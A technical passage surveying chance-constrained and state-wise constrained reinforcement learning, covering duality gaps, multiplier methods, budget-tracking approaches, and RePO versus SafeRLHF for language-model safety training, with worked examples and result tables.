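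Otherwise, the optimal policy can behave in ways a designer may not want. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications because, when every safe option has a high cost, the policy may choose options likely to violate safety. The agent in the two-step example earns nothing in 81% of episodes and takes every available risk in the rest. The constraint also gives a drone that has strayed into a no-fly zone no further reason to leave. A designer who cares about the number of violations as well as their probability could add an expected-cost budget for violations.

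### The price in states

The flag at most doubles the number of states. But if a trajectory is bad only when its total cost exceeds a limit, the agent has to track the accumulated cost. With whole-number costs and a limit of 25, this multiplies the number of states by 27 (one for each total from 0 to 25, and one for "over the limit"). Three such limits multiply it by 27³, or about 20,000.

More precise costs make this harder, because costs with k binary digits can produce on the order of 2ᵏ different totals. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) add the accumulated cost to the state to handle a stricter constraint. Their exact method runs in polynomial time only if the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

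Tasks without a final step raise two further problems. First, the constraint may be impossible to meet. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of violating safety at every step, it has a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps and no chance of staying safe forever. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows that the constraint can still be met if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose a controller shrinks the system's expected squared distance from a target by 10% per step, and the system starts a tenth as far from the target as the nearest unsafe state. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 0.1²/(1 − 0.9) = 10%, even if individual disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

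The second problem is that the reward is discounted but the probability of a violation is not, so one occupancy measure no longer determines both, as happens whenever two discount factors differ. Cordiano and colleagues therefore add the current discount weight to the state, along with the flag and an indicator for the first violation. To handle continuous states and actions, they learn an approximate dual function instead of storing a table.

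They prove strong duality for this formulation and report that their algorithm converges to an optimal, feasible deterministic policy. Such a guarantee can't hold for every problem. In the two-step example, a deterministic policy violates the constraint with certainty unless it always plays safe, even if it can see the flag.

*Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) proves strong duality under the necessary kind of assumption, namely that the best policy's failure probability changes continuously with the multiplier. If that probability equals δ at some λ, the policy at that λ maximizes the Lagrangian and meets the constraint with equality, so it is optimal by the test of Beutler and Ross described earlier. The assumption is plausible for a robot in random wind that can steer slightly farther from an obstacle as λ rises.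 It fails in the two-step example, where the failure probability jumps from 1 to 0 at λ = 2.

### Limiting the sum of the probabilities

The usual way to avoid a larger state is to use the stricter substitute described earlier, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. This makes the agent more cautious. In the two-step example, the expected number of risky actions equals the reward, so the agent earns 0.19 with or without memory.

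A 2015 method combined this approximation with a dual. The approximation solves a different problem, whose optimum is worse than the original problem's. Its summed constraint is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, so the approximate problem has no duality gap (in the example, its dual value is also 0.19). *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) criticizes the method for having a nonzero duality gap, which is a less accurate description of the flaw.

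Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the shortfall. For a task with N steps, they require the average fraction of safe steps to be at least 1 − δ/N, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. The argument has three parts:

1. Any policy that meets the summed constraint also meets the chance constraint, so the best reward under the chance constraint is at least as high.
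2. A bad trajectory has at most N unsafe steps. A policy that meets the chance constraint therefore has at most Nδ unsafe steps on average, and its reward can't exceed the best reward under that looser budget.
3. By the supporting line from the proof of strong duality, loosening the budget from δ to Nδ raises the best reward by at most the multiplier times the change in the budget.

Let Ĵ be the best reward under the summed constraint, and let λ̂ be the best multiplier when the constraint is on the fraction of safe steps. The best reward J* under the chance constraint then satisfies

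Ĵ ≤ J* ≤ Ĵ + λ̂δ(N − 1)/N.

In the two-step example λ̂ is 2, so the upper bound is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. An agent with memory attains this bound. The minimum of the chance-constrained dual function lies in the same range, so the duality gap is at most 0.19. The actual gap without memory is 0.18.

The bound is proportional to δ, but a strict safety requirement may not make the loss small. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, λ̂ itself depends on δ and is larger when the constraint is harder to satisfy. The relative loss may also stay the same as δ shrinks. In the 100-step version of the example, the summed constraint allows a reward of δ, while an agent with memory can earn 100δ, so the approximation gives up 99% of the reward however small δ is.

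### Training on the probability itself

Chen and colleagues also derive a gradient for P(bad), so a policy can learn from the chance constraint directly. The standard policy gradient credits each action with the rewards that follow it, whereas theirs uses 1 if the whole trajectory was safe and 0 otherwise. A trajectory with even one unsafe step therefore gives no information about safety. A second version replaces the outcome of the remaining steps with an estimated probability of staying safe, so the safe beginning of an unsafe trajectory still counts. In a navigation task with five obstacles, this version converged faster and varied less between runs.

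In the same task, the researchers compared many fixed penalties on the probability of a violation with many on the number of unsafe steps. At equal levels of safety, penalizing the probability earned more on average. They then tested a simulated moon lander, which had to keep its speed below a limit throughout, and two Safety Gym robots:

| Constraint in training | Lander: safe | Point robot: return | Point robot: safe | Car: return | Car: safe |
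|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 14.8 | 80.6% | 17.7 | 79.9% |
| Cumulative | 89.0% | 5.6 | 89.4% | 7.9 | 89.4% |
| Probability | 95.3% | 6.8 | 94.3% | 14.6 | 99.1% |

The researchers see the Safety Gym results as support for their theorem, which predicts that the summed constraint makes a policy too cautious. In the lander test, however, the version with the summed constraint was not cautious enough to reach the 95% target. A policy that met the theorem's constraint would have been safe in at least 95% of landings, so the trained policy either failed to meet that constraint or was trained with a looser one. In the robot tests, the two constrained versions also used different learning algorithms, and the point robot's returns varied by about 6 between runs.

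The trained policies depend only on the current state, so a duality gap is possible, and the theoretical guarantees therefore apply to averages over training. If the algorithm nearly maximizes the Lagrangian in every round, the average return is close to J* or better, and the average probability of safety is at least 1 − δ in the long run. In the two-step example, such an algorithm would switch between always taking the risk, in 19% of rounds, and never taking it. Its average reward would be 0.38, almost twice that of the best memoryless policy, but no single policy from training would be worth keeping.

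Earlier work tried to stop this kind of oscillation by controlling the multiplier. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, treat the probability of safety as the output of a feedback loop. Their method, SPIL, adjusts the multiplier with proportional-integral control and limits the integral term so that a long run of violations can't make the multiplier overshoot. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version, reports steady learning and better performance than previous methods in a car-following task.

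The two-step example shows what proportional control can do when there is a gap. Suppose a memoryless policy learns by small gradient steps. The best such policy, p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, is a balance point at λ = 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because neither probability then has any reason to change. But the balance is unstable. When one risk becomes more likely, the other adds less to P(bad) and becomes more attractive. If both probabilities move together and x is their distance from 0.1, the equation of motion near the balance point is

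x″ + (1.62β − 1.11)x′ + 1.62αx = 0,

where α is the speed of the multiplier and β is the proportional gain. Without proportional control the friction is negative, so the oscillation grows. With β above about 0.69 the friction is positive, and the policy settles at 0.1 if it starts close enough. Proportional control can therefore find the best memoryless policy even though no fixed multiplier can, but it can't recover the 0.18 that requires memory.

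### Certifying the probability from data

A designer also needs to know whether a trained policy meets the limit. Testing each candidate policy separately takes many trajectories, and the number of candidates can be enormous. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) compute the violation probability with a recursion that reuses the same data for every policy.

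They call a trajectory bad if its discounted total cost exceeds a limit. The agent tracks the budget b that remains. Let q(s, b, t) be the probability that the budget runs out by the final step H, starting from state s at step t. Then

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, t + 1),

where the sum runs over next states s′, a is the policy's action, and b′ is the budget left after paying for it. At step H, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. In the two-step example, with a cost of 1 per risk and a budget of zero, the recursion gives p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂, which is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 for the best memoryless policy.

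When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm samples next states for every state-action pair and builds a set of plausible distributions for each. It then replaces the sum with its highest value over those sets. With high probability, the result is an upper bound on the violation probability of every policy at once, including one the algorithm picks after seeing the data. The algorithm also rounds costs up and budgets down, and leaves a margin for costs after step H, so rounding can't make an unsafe policy look safe.

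With S states and A actions, the number of samples needed is on the order of

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) + SA/((1 − γ)ρ²),

leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of possible next states, which the theorem assumes has a fixed limit. The error in reward is ε, and ρ is a safety margin. The algorithm competes only with policies whose violation probability, after rounding, is at least ρ below the limit. A lower bound in the paper matches this rate. The first term is the same as for an ordinary MDP, so the chance constraint adds only the second. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, the two terms come to 4 million and 250,000 samples per state-action pair, before constants.

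The guarantee covers the amount of data but not the computation. It assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy, and Lu and Yi prove by reduction from the knapsack problem that exact planning over deterministic policies is NP-hard. The enlarged table can also be huge. With γ = 0.99, a cost limit of 5 and the theorem's rounding, each original state needs about 64,000 budget levels at each of 1,400 steps, or about 90 million entries. The guarantee also applies only to deterministic policies, which can earn nothing in the two-step example.

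For randomized policies, the paper gives a gradient method that tests its final candidate on fresh trajectories. With one constraint, ρ = 0.02 and 95% confidence, the test takes about 18,000 trajectories. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that the problem is unresolved. The optimization has only a local guarantee.

Lu and Yi tested the deterministic method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the probability of excessive line overload could be at most 15%. They compared it with a limit on expected overload strict enough to imply the same 15%. Even with the true transition probabilities, the expected-cost version earned 4.455, 0.2% less than the chance-constrained optimum of 4.464. The methods differed much more in how much data they needed. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the certificate method found the optimum in all 60 trials, while the expected-cost version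 returned no policy with 10,000 or fewer.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

Uncertain transition probabilities can produce a duality gap even when the constraint is on an expected value. The counterexample in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* has two states. The agent earns 1 for each step in state A and must also spend some time in state B, where it earns nothing. From A it can stay or try to move to B, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From B it always returns to A. The discount factor is 0.5.

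The designer wants both the reward and the time in B to be acceptable in the worst case. The reward is worst when attempts succeed 75% of the time, which keeps the agent away from A, while the time in B is worst when they succeed only 25% of the time. The two worst-case values therefore come from different occupancy measures.

The paper's own numbers require a discounted time in B of 1. No policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so its stated gap of 21/22 is not valid. But the example works with a requirement of 0.1:

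| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case time in B |
|---|---|---|
| Never tries | 2 | 0 |
| Tries 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| Always tries | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| Draws "always tries" with probability 0.45, otherwise "never tries" | 1.755 | 0.1 |

The third policy satisfies the requirement with strict inequality, so Slater's condition holds. The best policy that makes a fresh choice at each visit to A earns 1.727. The minimum of the dual function is 1.755, which leaves a gap of about 0.027.

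The mixture in the last row closes this gap. The worst case of a mixture is at least the average of its policies' worst cases, so allowing mixtures makes the best reward concave in the requirement again. With known dynamics, a policy that randomizes at each visit could match the mixture, but here the probability needed depends on the unknown dynamics. The agent would have to try 42% of the time to match the mixture's worst-case time in B, and 37% to match its worst-case reward. The paper cites Zhang et al. (2024) for a proof that a different policy space restores strong duality.

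The paper's algorithm, RRPO, avoids multipliers altogether. It keeps a floor on the reward and checks the current policy's worst-case values in each round:

1. If every constraint holds and the reward reaches the floor, both within a tolerance, it saves the policy and resets the floor to that policy's reward.
2. If a constraint fails, it takes a gradient step to improve that constraint.
3. If only the reward falls short, it takes a gradient step to improve the reward.

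(As printed, the first case leaves the policy unchanged, so a working version also needs a step that pushes the reward above the new floor.)

In a grid world where the agent might slip during testing, RRPO learned a longer, safer route, while a similar algorithm that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO collected more reward than a robust method that used multipliers. This result doesn't show that the duality gap caused the difference, and the paper notes that multiplier methods may still converge when there is a gap.

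After T rounds, RRPO's reward falls short of the best by at most a term of order 1/√T plus a term of order c. Here c is the largest difference between the probabilities that two plausible transition distributions assign to the same event. More training doesn't reduce the second term. The first version of the paper omitted this term, and the error came to light in a discussion during peer review. In the two-state example that motivated the algorithm, c is 0.5, so the guarantee is weak.

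## State-wise constraints and budgets of zero

A chance constraint still allows a few bad trajectories. A designer who can't accept any of them needs a state-wise constraint, but researchers use that term for several different requirements. In the table, V_C(s) is the expected discounted cost of an episode that starts in state s.

| Demand | Condition | Part of the strong duality proof that can fail |
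|---|---|---|
| No violation | c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 at every step | Slater's condition |
| A limit from every start state | V_C(s) ≤ d for every start state s | Concavity, for policies without memory |
| A limit at every moment | Total cost so far ≤ B, on every trajectory | Concavity, if the price is on the worst-case cost |

Paternain and colleagues derive strong duality from Slater's condition and the concavity of the best reward J*(b) in the budget b. State-wise constraints and budgets of zero can each break one of these conditions, with different consequences for the multiplier.

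### A budget of zero

If costs can't be negative, an agent's expected cost is zero exactly when it avoids all costs. "No violation" is therefore an expected-cost constraint with d = 0. One multiplier is enough, and a finite problem still has no duality gap. But Slater's condition fails, because no policy can have an expected cost strictly below zero.

The multiplier update becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_C, which can never lower λ. This does little harm in the fast/slow example, since every λ of at least 1 is optimal. With the gradual updates used earlier, p now changes at the rate 1 − λ and λ at the rate 0.01p. If λ starts at 0 and p at 1, the agent chooses fast every time for the first 100 time units, until λ reaches 1. Over the next 16 units, p falls to zero and λ rises to 1.1. Both then stay at those values instead of oscillating, because nothing lowers λ.

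Overshooting is harmless in any finite problem if the agent finds the best policy for each λ. Let λ* be a best multiplier and let λ be larger. Then for every policy π,

L(π, λ) = L(π, λ*) − (λ − λ*) J_C(π) ≤ J* − (λ − λ*) J_C(π).

Any policy with positive cost therefore has a Lagrangian value below J*, so only safe policies maximize the Lagrangian. One of the maximizers is deterministic, as in every ordinary MDP, so the agent doesn't need to randomize either.

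If the measured cost never quite reaches zero, λ never stops rising. For example, if the agent keeps exploring and chooses the fast action 1% of the time, λ rises by another 10 over 100,000 time units. A very large λ magnifies every error in the estimated cost, so a harmless action with a slightly wrong estimate can look worse than doing nothing.

With continuous actions, there may be no finite multiplier λ for which g(λ) = J*. Suppose the agent picks an action a from [0, 1], receives a reward of √a and incurs a cost of a, with a budget of zero. Only a = 0 meets the budget, so J* = 0. For λ ≥ 1/2, the Lagrangian √a − λa is largest at a = 1/(4λ²), so g(λ) = 1/(4λ) > 0.

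| λ | Best action | Reward | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The dual function gets as close to zero as we like, so the duality gap is zero. But no finite λ attains the minimum, and the best action at every λ violates the constraint. This happens because J*(b) = √b is infinitely steep at b = 0, which makes the supporting line in the proof of strong duality vertical there. If an agent found the best action before every update, with η = 0.01, then after a million updates λ would be near 20, the action would be about 0.00065, and the total cost would be about 2,000. The total cost would continue to grow without limit.

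A small positive budget fixes this. With d = 0.01, the best multiplier is 5 and the agent gets a reward of 0.1. A fixed penalty for any violation, regardless of its size, also works. If we subtract λ from the reward whenever a is above zero, the agent scores at most 1 − λ for violating the constraint, so any λ above 1 makes a = 0 the best choice.

A designer who knows the dynamics may not need a Lagrange multiplier. Gan and Mandal note that a constraint that must hold at every step with probability one often amounts to a list of permitted actions for each state and time. The designer can then delete the other actions and solve an ordinary MDP.

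### A limit from every start state

In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object that a limit on cost averaged over start states lets an agent be unsafe from some of them if it is safe enough from others. They instead require V_C(s) ≤ d for every start state s from which some policy can achieve it, so each of these states has its own multiplier λ(s). They assume strong duality for simplicity and acknowledge that it may fail in complex environments.

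A small example shows that it can. Half of all episodes start at a gate and half in the yard behind it. At the gate, the agent can enter the yard or end the episode with zero reward and cost. In the yard, it can cross fast, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slowly, for a reward of −1 and no cost. There is no discounting, and the expected cost from each start may be at most 0.5. Always crossing slowly has zero cost from either start, so Slater's condition holds.

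| Policy | Average reward | Cost from the gate | Cost from the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters, crosses fast half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enters, always crosses fast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays out, always crosses slowly if it starts in the yard | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Draws one of the last two with a fair coin | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy without memory can cross fast at most half the time, because of the episodes that start in the yard. Crossing then earns at most 0 on average, so the best reward is 0. For any multipliers, the Lagrangian values of the second and third policies average 0.25, because their costs average exactly 0.5 from each start. At least one of the two values is therefore 0.25 or more, so the dual function never falls below 0.25. It equals 0.25 when the multipliers are 0 for the gate and 1.5 for the yard, so the duality gap is 0.25.

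In terms of occupancy measures, each start state produces its own measure, and one policy has to produce both. The share of fast crossings among all crossings must be the same in each:

μ_gate(yard, fast) · μ_yard(yard) = μ_yard(yard, fast) · μ_gate(yard).

This equation multiplies unknowns by each other, so averaging two solutions need not give another solution. For example, the coin-drawing policy crosses fast in all the episodes that start at the gate and reach the yard, but in only half of those that start in the yard. The gap that *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* found with uncertain dynamics has a similar cause, since there too one policy had to produce several occupancy measures.

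An agent can close the gap by remembering where it started. If it started at the gate, it enters the yard half the time and then always crosses fast. If it started in the yard, it crosses fast half the time. This policy earns 0.25 and meets both limits. It might still worry a designer, because an agent that has just entered from the gate has an expected future cost of 1, twice the limit for an episode that starts in the yard. Gan and Mandal's constraint forbids this policy because it limits expected future cost after every possible history.

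Their constraint is stricter but has a convenient structure. A mixture of two policies that respect the limits after every history respects them too, so convexity returns for agents that can use their whole history. However, a multiplier for every history would be hopeless, since the number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Gan and Mandal instead keep, for each state, the set of (reward, cost) pairs that some permitted policy can deliver from there:

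1. Start every state with a square large enough to contain every conceivable pair.
2. Recompute each state's set. A pair stays if the agent can produce it by choosing among its actions, possibly at random, and promising one pair from the current set of each possible next state.
3. Remove pairs whose cost exceeds the state's limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The sets can only shrink, and they converge to the pairs that are really achievable.

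The agent stores the promised pair of reward and cost values and updates it at every step. It needs no other memory, however long the episode. The algorithm rounds the sets to a grid, which makes it run in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor γ. But the grid grows quickly as γ increases. For tolerances of 0.5 in reward and 1 in cost, the theorem's spacing gives about 160,000 grid points per state at γ = 0.9 and 1.6 billion at γ = 0.99. Gan and Mandal's implementation therefore searches only for the corners of each set.

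### A network of multipliers

A robot with continuous states has infinitely many constraints of the form V_C(s) ≤ d, so a table cannot hold a multiplier for each. Ma and colleagues instead train a neural network that takes in a state and outputs its multiplier, λ(s). *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a comparison of safe reinforcement learning methods for driving, uses the same kind of network with a Softplus function at the end to keep the output positive. Each update adjusts the weights to raise λ(s) where V_C(s) exceeds d and lower it elsewhere. The algorithm samples from all the states the agent has visited, so in practice the limit applies well beyond the start states.

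In some states no policy is safe. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car that can brake at 5 meters per second squared. At 20 meters per second it needs 40 meters to stop, so it is certain to hit an obstacle 30 meters ahead. V_C(s) then exceeds the limit under every policy, so every update increases λ(s). If the excess is always at least 1 and η = 0.01, an independently updated multiplier grows by at least 0.01 per update and never converges. As λ(s) grows, reward matters less in that state, and the policy there approaches the one with the lowest V_C(s), which for the car means braking as hard as it can.

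Ma and colleagues use this divergence as a warning signal. They interpret a multiplier of zero as a state well inside the safe region, a finite positive one as a state on its boundary, and an infinite one as a state where safety is impossible. In practice, they count a multiplier as infinite when it exceeds a chosen threshold, which was 2 in their experiments. In one episode, moving blocks hemmed in a simulated robot and the multiplier rose above 2. The robot turned around and waited. When a block moved away, the multiplier dropped to a finite value and the robot steered around the remaining obstacles. The multiplier was zero near the robot's destination. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses the same interpretation in a motion planner for self-driving cars.

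This reading depends on Slater's condition. In the square-root example the multiplier also diverges, even though a = 0 is safe. So with a budget of zero, a diverging multiplier can mean either that no policy is safe or that the reward gained per unit of cost grows without bound as the cost approaches zero.

Ma and colleagues compared their method with standard multiplier methods on two Safety Gym tasks that allowed at most 10% of an agent's actions to be dangerous. An episode counted as dangerous if it exceeded this limit.

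| Task | Method | Return | Dangerous actions | Dangerous episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, buttons | Multiplier network | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point robot, buttons | TRPO-Lag | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point robot, buttons | PPO-Lag | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car, goals | Multiplier network | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car, goals | TRPO-Lag | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car, goals | PPO-Lag | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

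The baselines' averages were near or above the limit, and about half or more of their episodes exceeded it. The agents trained with the network averaged well below the limit and received less reward. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the extra margin. A single multiplier with a stricter budget could also provide that margin, but Ma and colleagues did not test this. The methods also used different underlying algorithms.

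### How oscillation spreads between states

A single multiplier tends to oscillate, and a multiplier network can oscillate more. Ma and colleagues list oscillation among the remaining weaknesses of their method. To reduce it, they update the policy and the multipliers at different intervals, and don't train the multiplier network until costs are close to the limit.

The network makes this worse because it can't change one state's multiplier alone. Suppose an update raises λ by 1 at the edge of an obstacle. If the network's output depends on its weights in a similar way at a safe spot nearby, λ might rise by 0.8 there too, and the agent starts to avoid the safe spot. Later updates lower λ at the safe spot, which also lowers it at the obstacle. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect and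 a second problem. Once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, its recent experience contains few states near it, so the network loses the high multiplier it had learned there even though the hazard remains.

Their method, ALaM, applies the augmented Lagrangian state by state. Let F(s) be the amount by which the cost from s exceeds its limit, and let ρ be the weight of the quadratic penalty. Training repeats these steps:

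1. Improve the policy on the augmented Lagrangian, whose effective price in state s is max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)). The price reacts to a violation at once, before the network has changed.
2. Compute this price for the new policy and use it as a target for λ(s).
3. Fit the network to the targets by least squares, in several small steps.
4. If the typical violation is still above 1/ρ, raise ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

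Where the target is above zero, the first small step of fitting it points in the same direction as the usual update, since the distance to the target is ρF(s). Later steps differ, provided that the targets stay fixed. In the example above, the first step wrongly raises λ at the safe spot. Because the target there has not moved, the next steps lower λ there again while they continue to raise it at the obstacle.

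Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimum and that any limit of the policies solves the constrained problem. They assume that the network can represent any function, that every policy update is exact, and that the reward is concave and the violation convex in the policy. The last assumption is strong, and the corridor with two junctions violates it. The usual remedy is to work with occupancy measures, but they explain that this is difficult with infinitely many state-wise constraints.

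The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists. In the square-root example, reward is concave and cost is convex, but there is no optimal multiplier. ALaM's λ would grow without limit there, although the action would still approach zero.

In experiments on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. The single multiplier and the ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier were steadier but often had lower returns. Replacing the least-squares fit with ordinary gradient updates, while keeping the quadratic penalty, made training oscillate more, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement.

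The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As a robot's speed increased, λ rose around obstacles, because the robot would need more room to brake, and fell inside them, because the robot would soon leave. The ordinary network gave nearly uniform high values at high speed.

The theory assumes a limit of zero, but the experiments relaxed it to 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. An unsafe step costs 1 and γ is 0.99, so from any one state this limit permits a 10% chance of an immediate unsafe step, or a certain unsafe step 230 steps later. The relaxation also affects the argument for using a network instead of a single multiplier. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single multiplier makes an agent too cautious in safe areas and still unsafe near hazards. That conflict would not arise in a finite problem with a limit of exactly zero and exact costs, because safe behavior incurs no penalty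 at any λ, so one sufficiently high λ suits every state. Their argument applies when the limit is positive or the cost estimates contain errors, as in their experiments.

### Tracking the budget instead of pricing it

McMahan and Zhu study anytime constraints, which require the accumulated cost to stay within a budget B at every moment of every trajectory. In one of their examples, the cost is fuel burned, the budget is the tank's capacity, and refueling has a negative cost. A trip that burns 60 liters and then takes on 30 has a total cost of 30, but a car with a 50-liter tank runs out of fuel before it reaches the station.

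Using a Lagrange multiplier for the worst-case cost can leave a duality gap. In the fast/slow example with B = 0.4, always choosing fast has a Lagrangian value of 1 − 0.6λ, and always choosing slow has a value of 0.4λ. A policy that sometimes chooses fast has the same worst-case cost as one that always does, and earns less. The dual function is therefore lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.4. But only slow is allowed, and it earns 0, so the gap is 0.4. Randomization closed this gap for the expected-cost constraint but can't here, because the worst-case cost of a mixture is the highest cost among its parts, not their average. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best reward can jump as the budget changes. In this example, it is 0 for budgets from 0 up to but not including 1, and 1 for budgets of 1 or more, so it is not a concave function of the budget.

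A flat penalty for exceeding the budget removes the gap, as it did in the square-root example, but the agent then has to know its accumulated cost. Suppose the budget is 1 and there are two steps. The first costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does, and the second offers a reward R at a cost of 1. An agent that can't see its past costs must always refuse the reward, while one that can see them gets R/2 on average. The loss from ignoring past costs is therefore R/2, which can be arbitrarily large.

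Once the state includes the accumulated cost, deterministic policies are enough, because if a safe policy randomizes between actions, each of them must be safe and the agent can take the best one. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm works forward from the start and lists every combination of state and accumulated cost that the agent can reach through actions that are certain to stay within budget. It then solves an ordinary MDP over these combinations.

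The list can be very long, and the problem is NP-hard even with a single state and two actions. The knapsack problem is a special case in which each step offers one item that the agent can take or leave. The reward is the item's value, the cost is its weight, and the budget is the knapsack's capacity. With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard.

When there is only one budget and the largest cost is moderate, McMahan and Zhu's approximation methods are efficient and earn the full optimal reward, but may exceed the budget by a small tolerance. McMahan's later algorithm, described earlier, gives up a little reward to stay strictly within the budget.

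Sootla and colleagues bring the same idea to deep reinforcement learning. Their method, Sauté RL, adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and each step changes it to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Dividing by γ restates the remainder in terms of the next step's costs, so the rule is the same at every step. The agent receives its usual reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, it stays negative, and the agent receives −n at every step, for some large n. If the fast/slow choice comes 100 times with a budget of 40 and no discounting, the agent can choose fast until z reaches zero and slow after that. It earns 40, the most any policy can earn under the average budget, and no episode exceeds the limit.

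The new problem is an ordinary MDP, so the Bellman equation holds and any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. Sootla and colleagues implement the change as a wrapper around the simulator, without modifying the learning algorithm. They can also start episodes with different values of z, which trains one policy for a range of budgets.

Sauté RL has no multiplier to oscillate, but n still acts as a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget. With γ = 0.99 and n = 10, the discounted penalties after a violation total 1,000. If we ignore the reward also lost after a violation, the agent would accept a 0.1% risk of one for any gain above 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty as n grows, and acknowledge that a finite n solves the infinite-penalty problem only approximately.

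An agent that can't observe its full state may not know what its actions will cost. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A earns more but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is clear. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and the budget for expected cost is 5.

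Tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 otherwise. The average is 5, so a rover that always takes tunnel A meets the budget, even though it drives on when the sensor reports rocks. Ho and colleagues call such behavior "stochastic self-destruction". Their constraint requires the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost to stay within budget after every history. The rover then takes tunnel A only if the sensor reports no rocks. They prove that deterministic policies are again enough. In the fast/slow example, an agent that randomizes would sometimes incur a cost of 1, which exceeds its budget of 0.4.

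### Average harm in language models

The same kind of offsetting occurs when developers train language models to be both helpful and safe. A common method, SafeRLHF, learns a cost for each response, positive if the response is unsafe and negative if it is safe, and uses a multiplier to keep the average cost at or below zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a very safe response can offset an unsafe one. If two prompts lead to responses with costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the constraint holds, even though the second response is unsafe.

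Their remedy, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The new cost is never negative, so its average can be zero only if every response is safe. In each batch, safe responses train the model only for helpfulness, while unsafe ones also carry a penalty with weight λ. As with any budget of zero, λ can only rise, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

They trained two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, and measured how often the responses were safe. They used the learned cost model to judge safety on one set of prompts and GPT-4 on another.

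| Model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | SafeRLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SafeRLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

SafeRLHF easily met its constraint on average cost in both cases, yet 9% and 23% of its responses were unsafe even by the standard it trained on. RePO did better on both measures without losing helpfulness, but it fell far short of making every response safe. On Llama its average cost was also much lower, so some of the improvement there may come from stronger safety training overall rather than from less offsetting of unsafe responses by safe ones. The Alpaca baseline was a model that the SafeRLHF team had released, so the two Alpaca versions may differ in other ways.

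Peng and colleagues say that strong duality is likely to fail under their strict constraint because Slater's condition may not hold. But in the idealized problem, where the model can adjust the probability of every response freely, the duality gap is zero as long as the reference model has some chance of giving a safe response to every prompt. Let β be the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. At a given λ, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^((R − λ max(C, 0))/β), where R is the reward, and then rescales. Unsafe responses become rare but never impossible, so no finite λ meets the constraint exactly, as in the square-root example. Their probabilities do fall quickly, though. With β = 1 and λ = 2, a response with a cost of 5 becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to an equally helpful safe one. In theory,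 then, capping λ reduces safety only slightly, and the unsafe responses that remain probably come from imperfect training and errors in the cost model.

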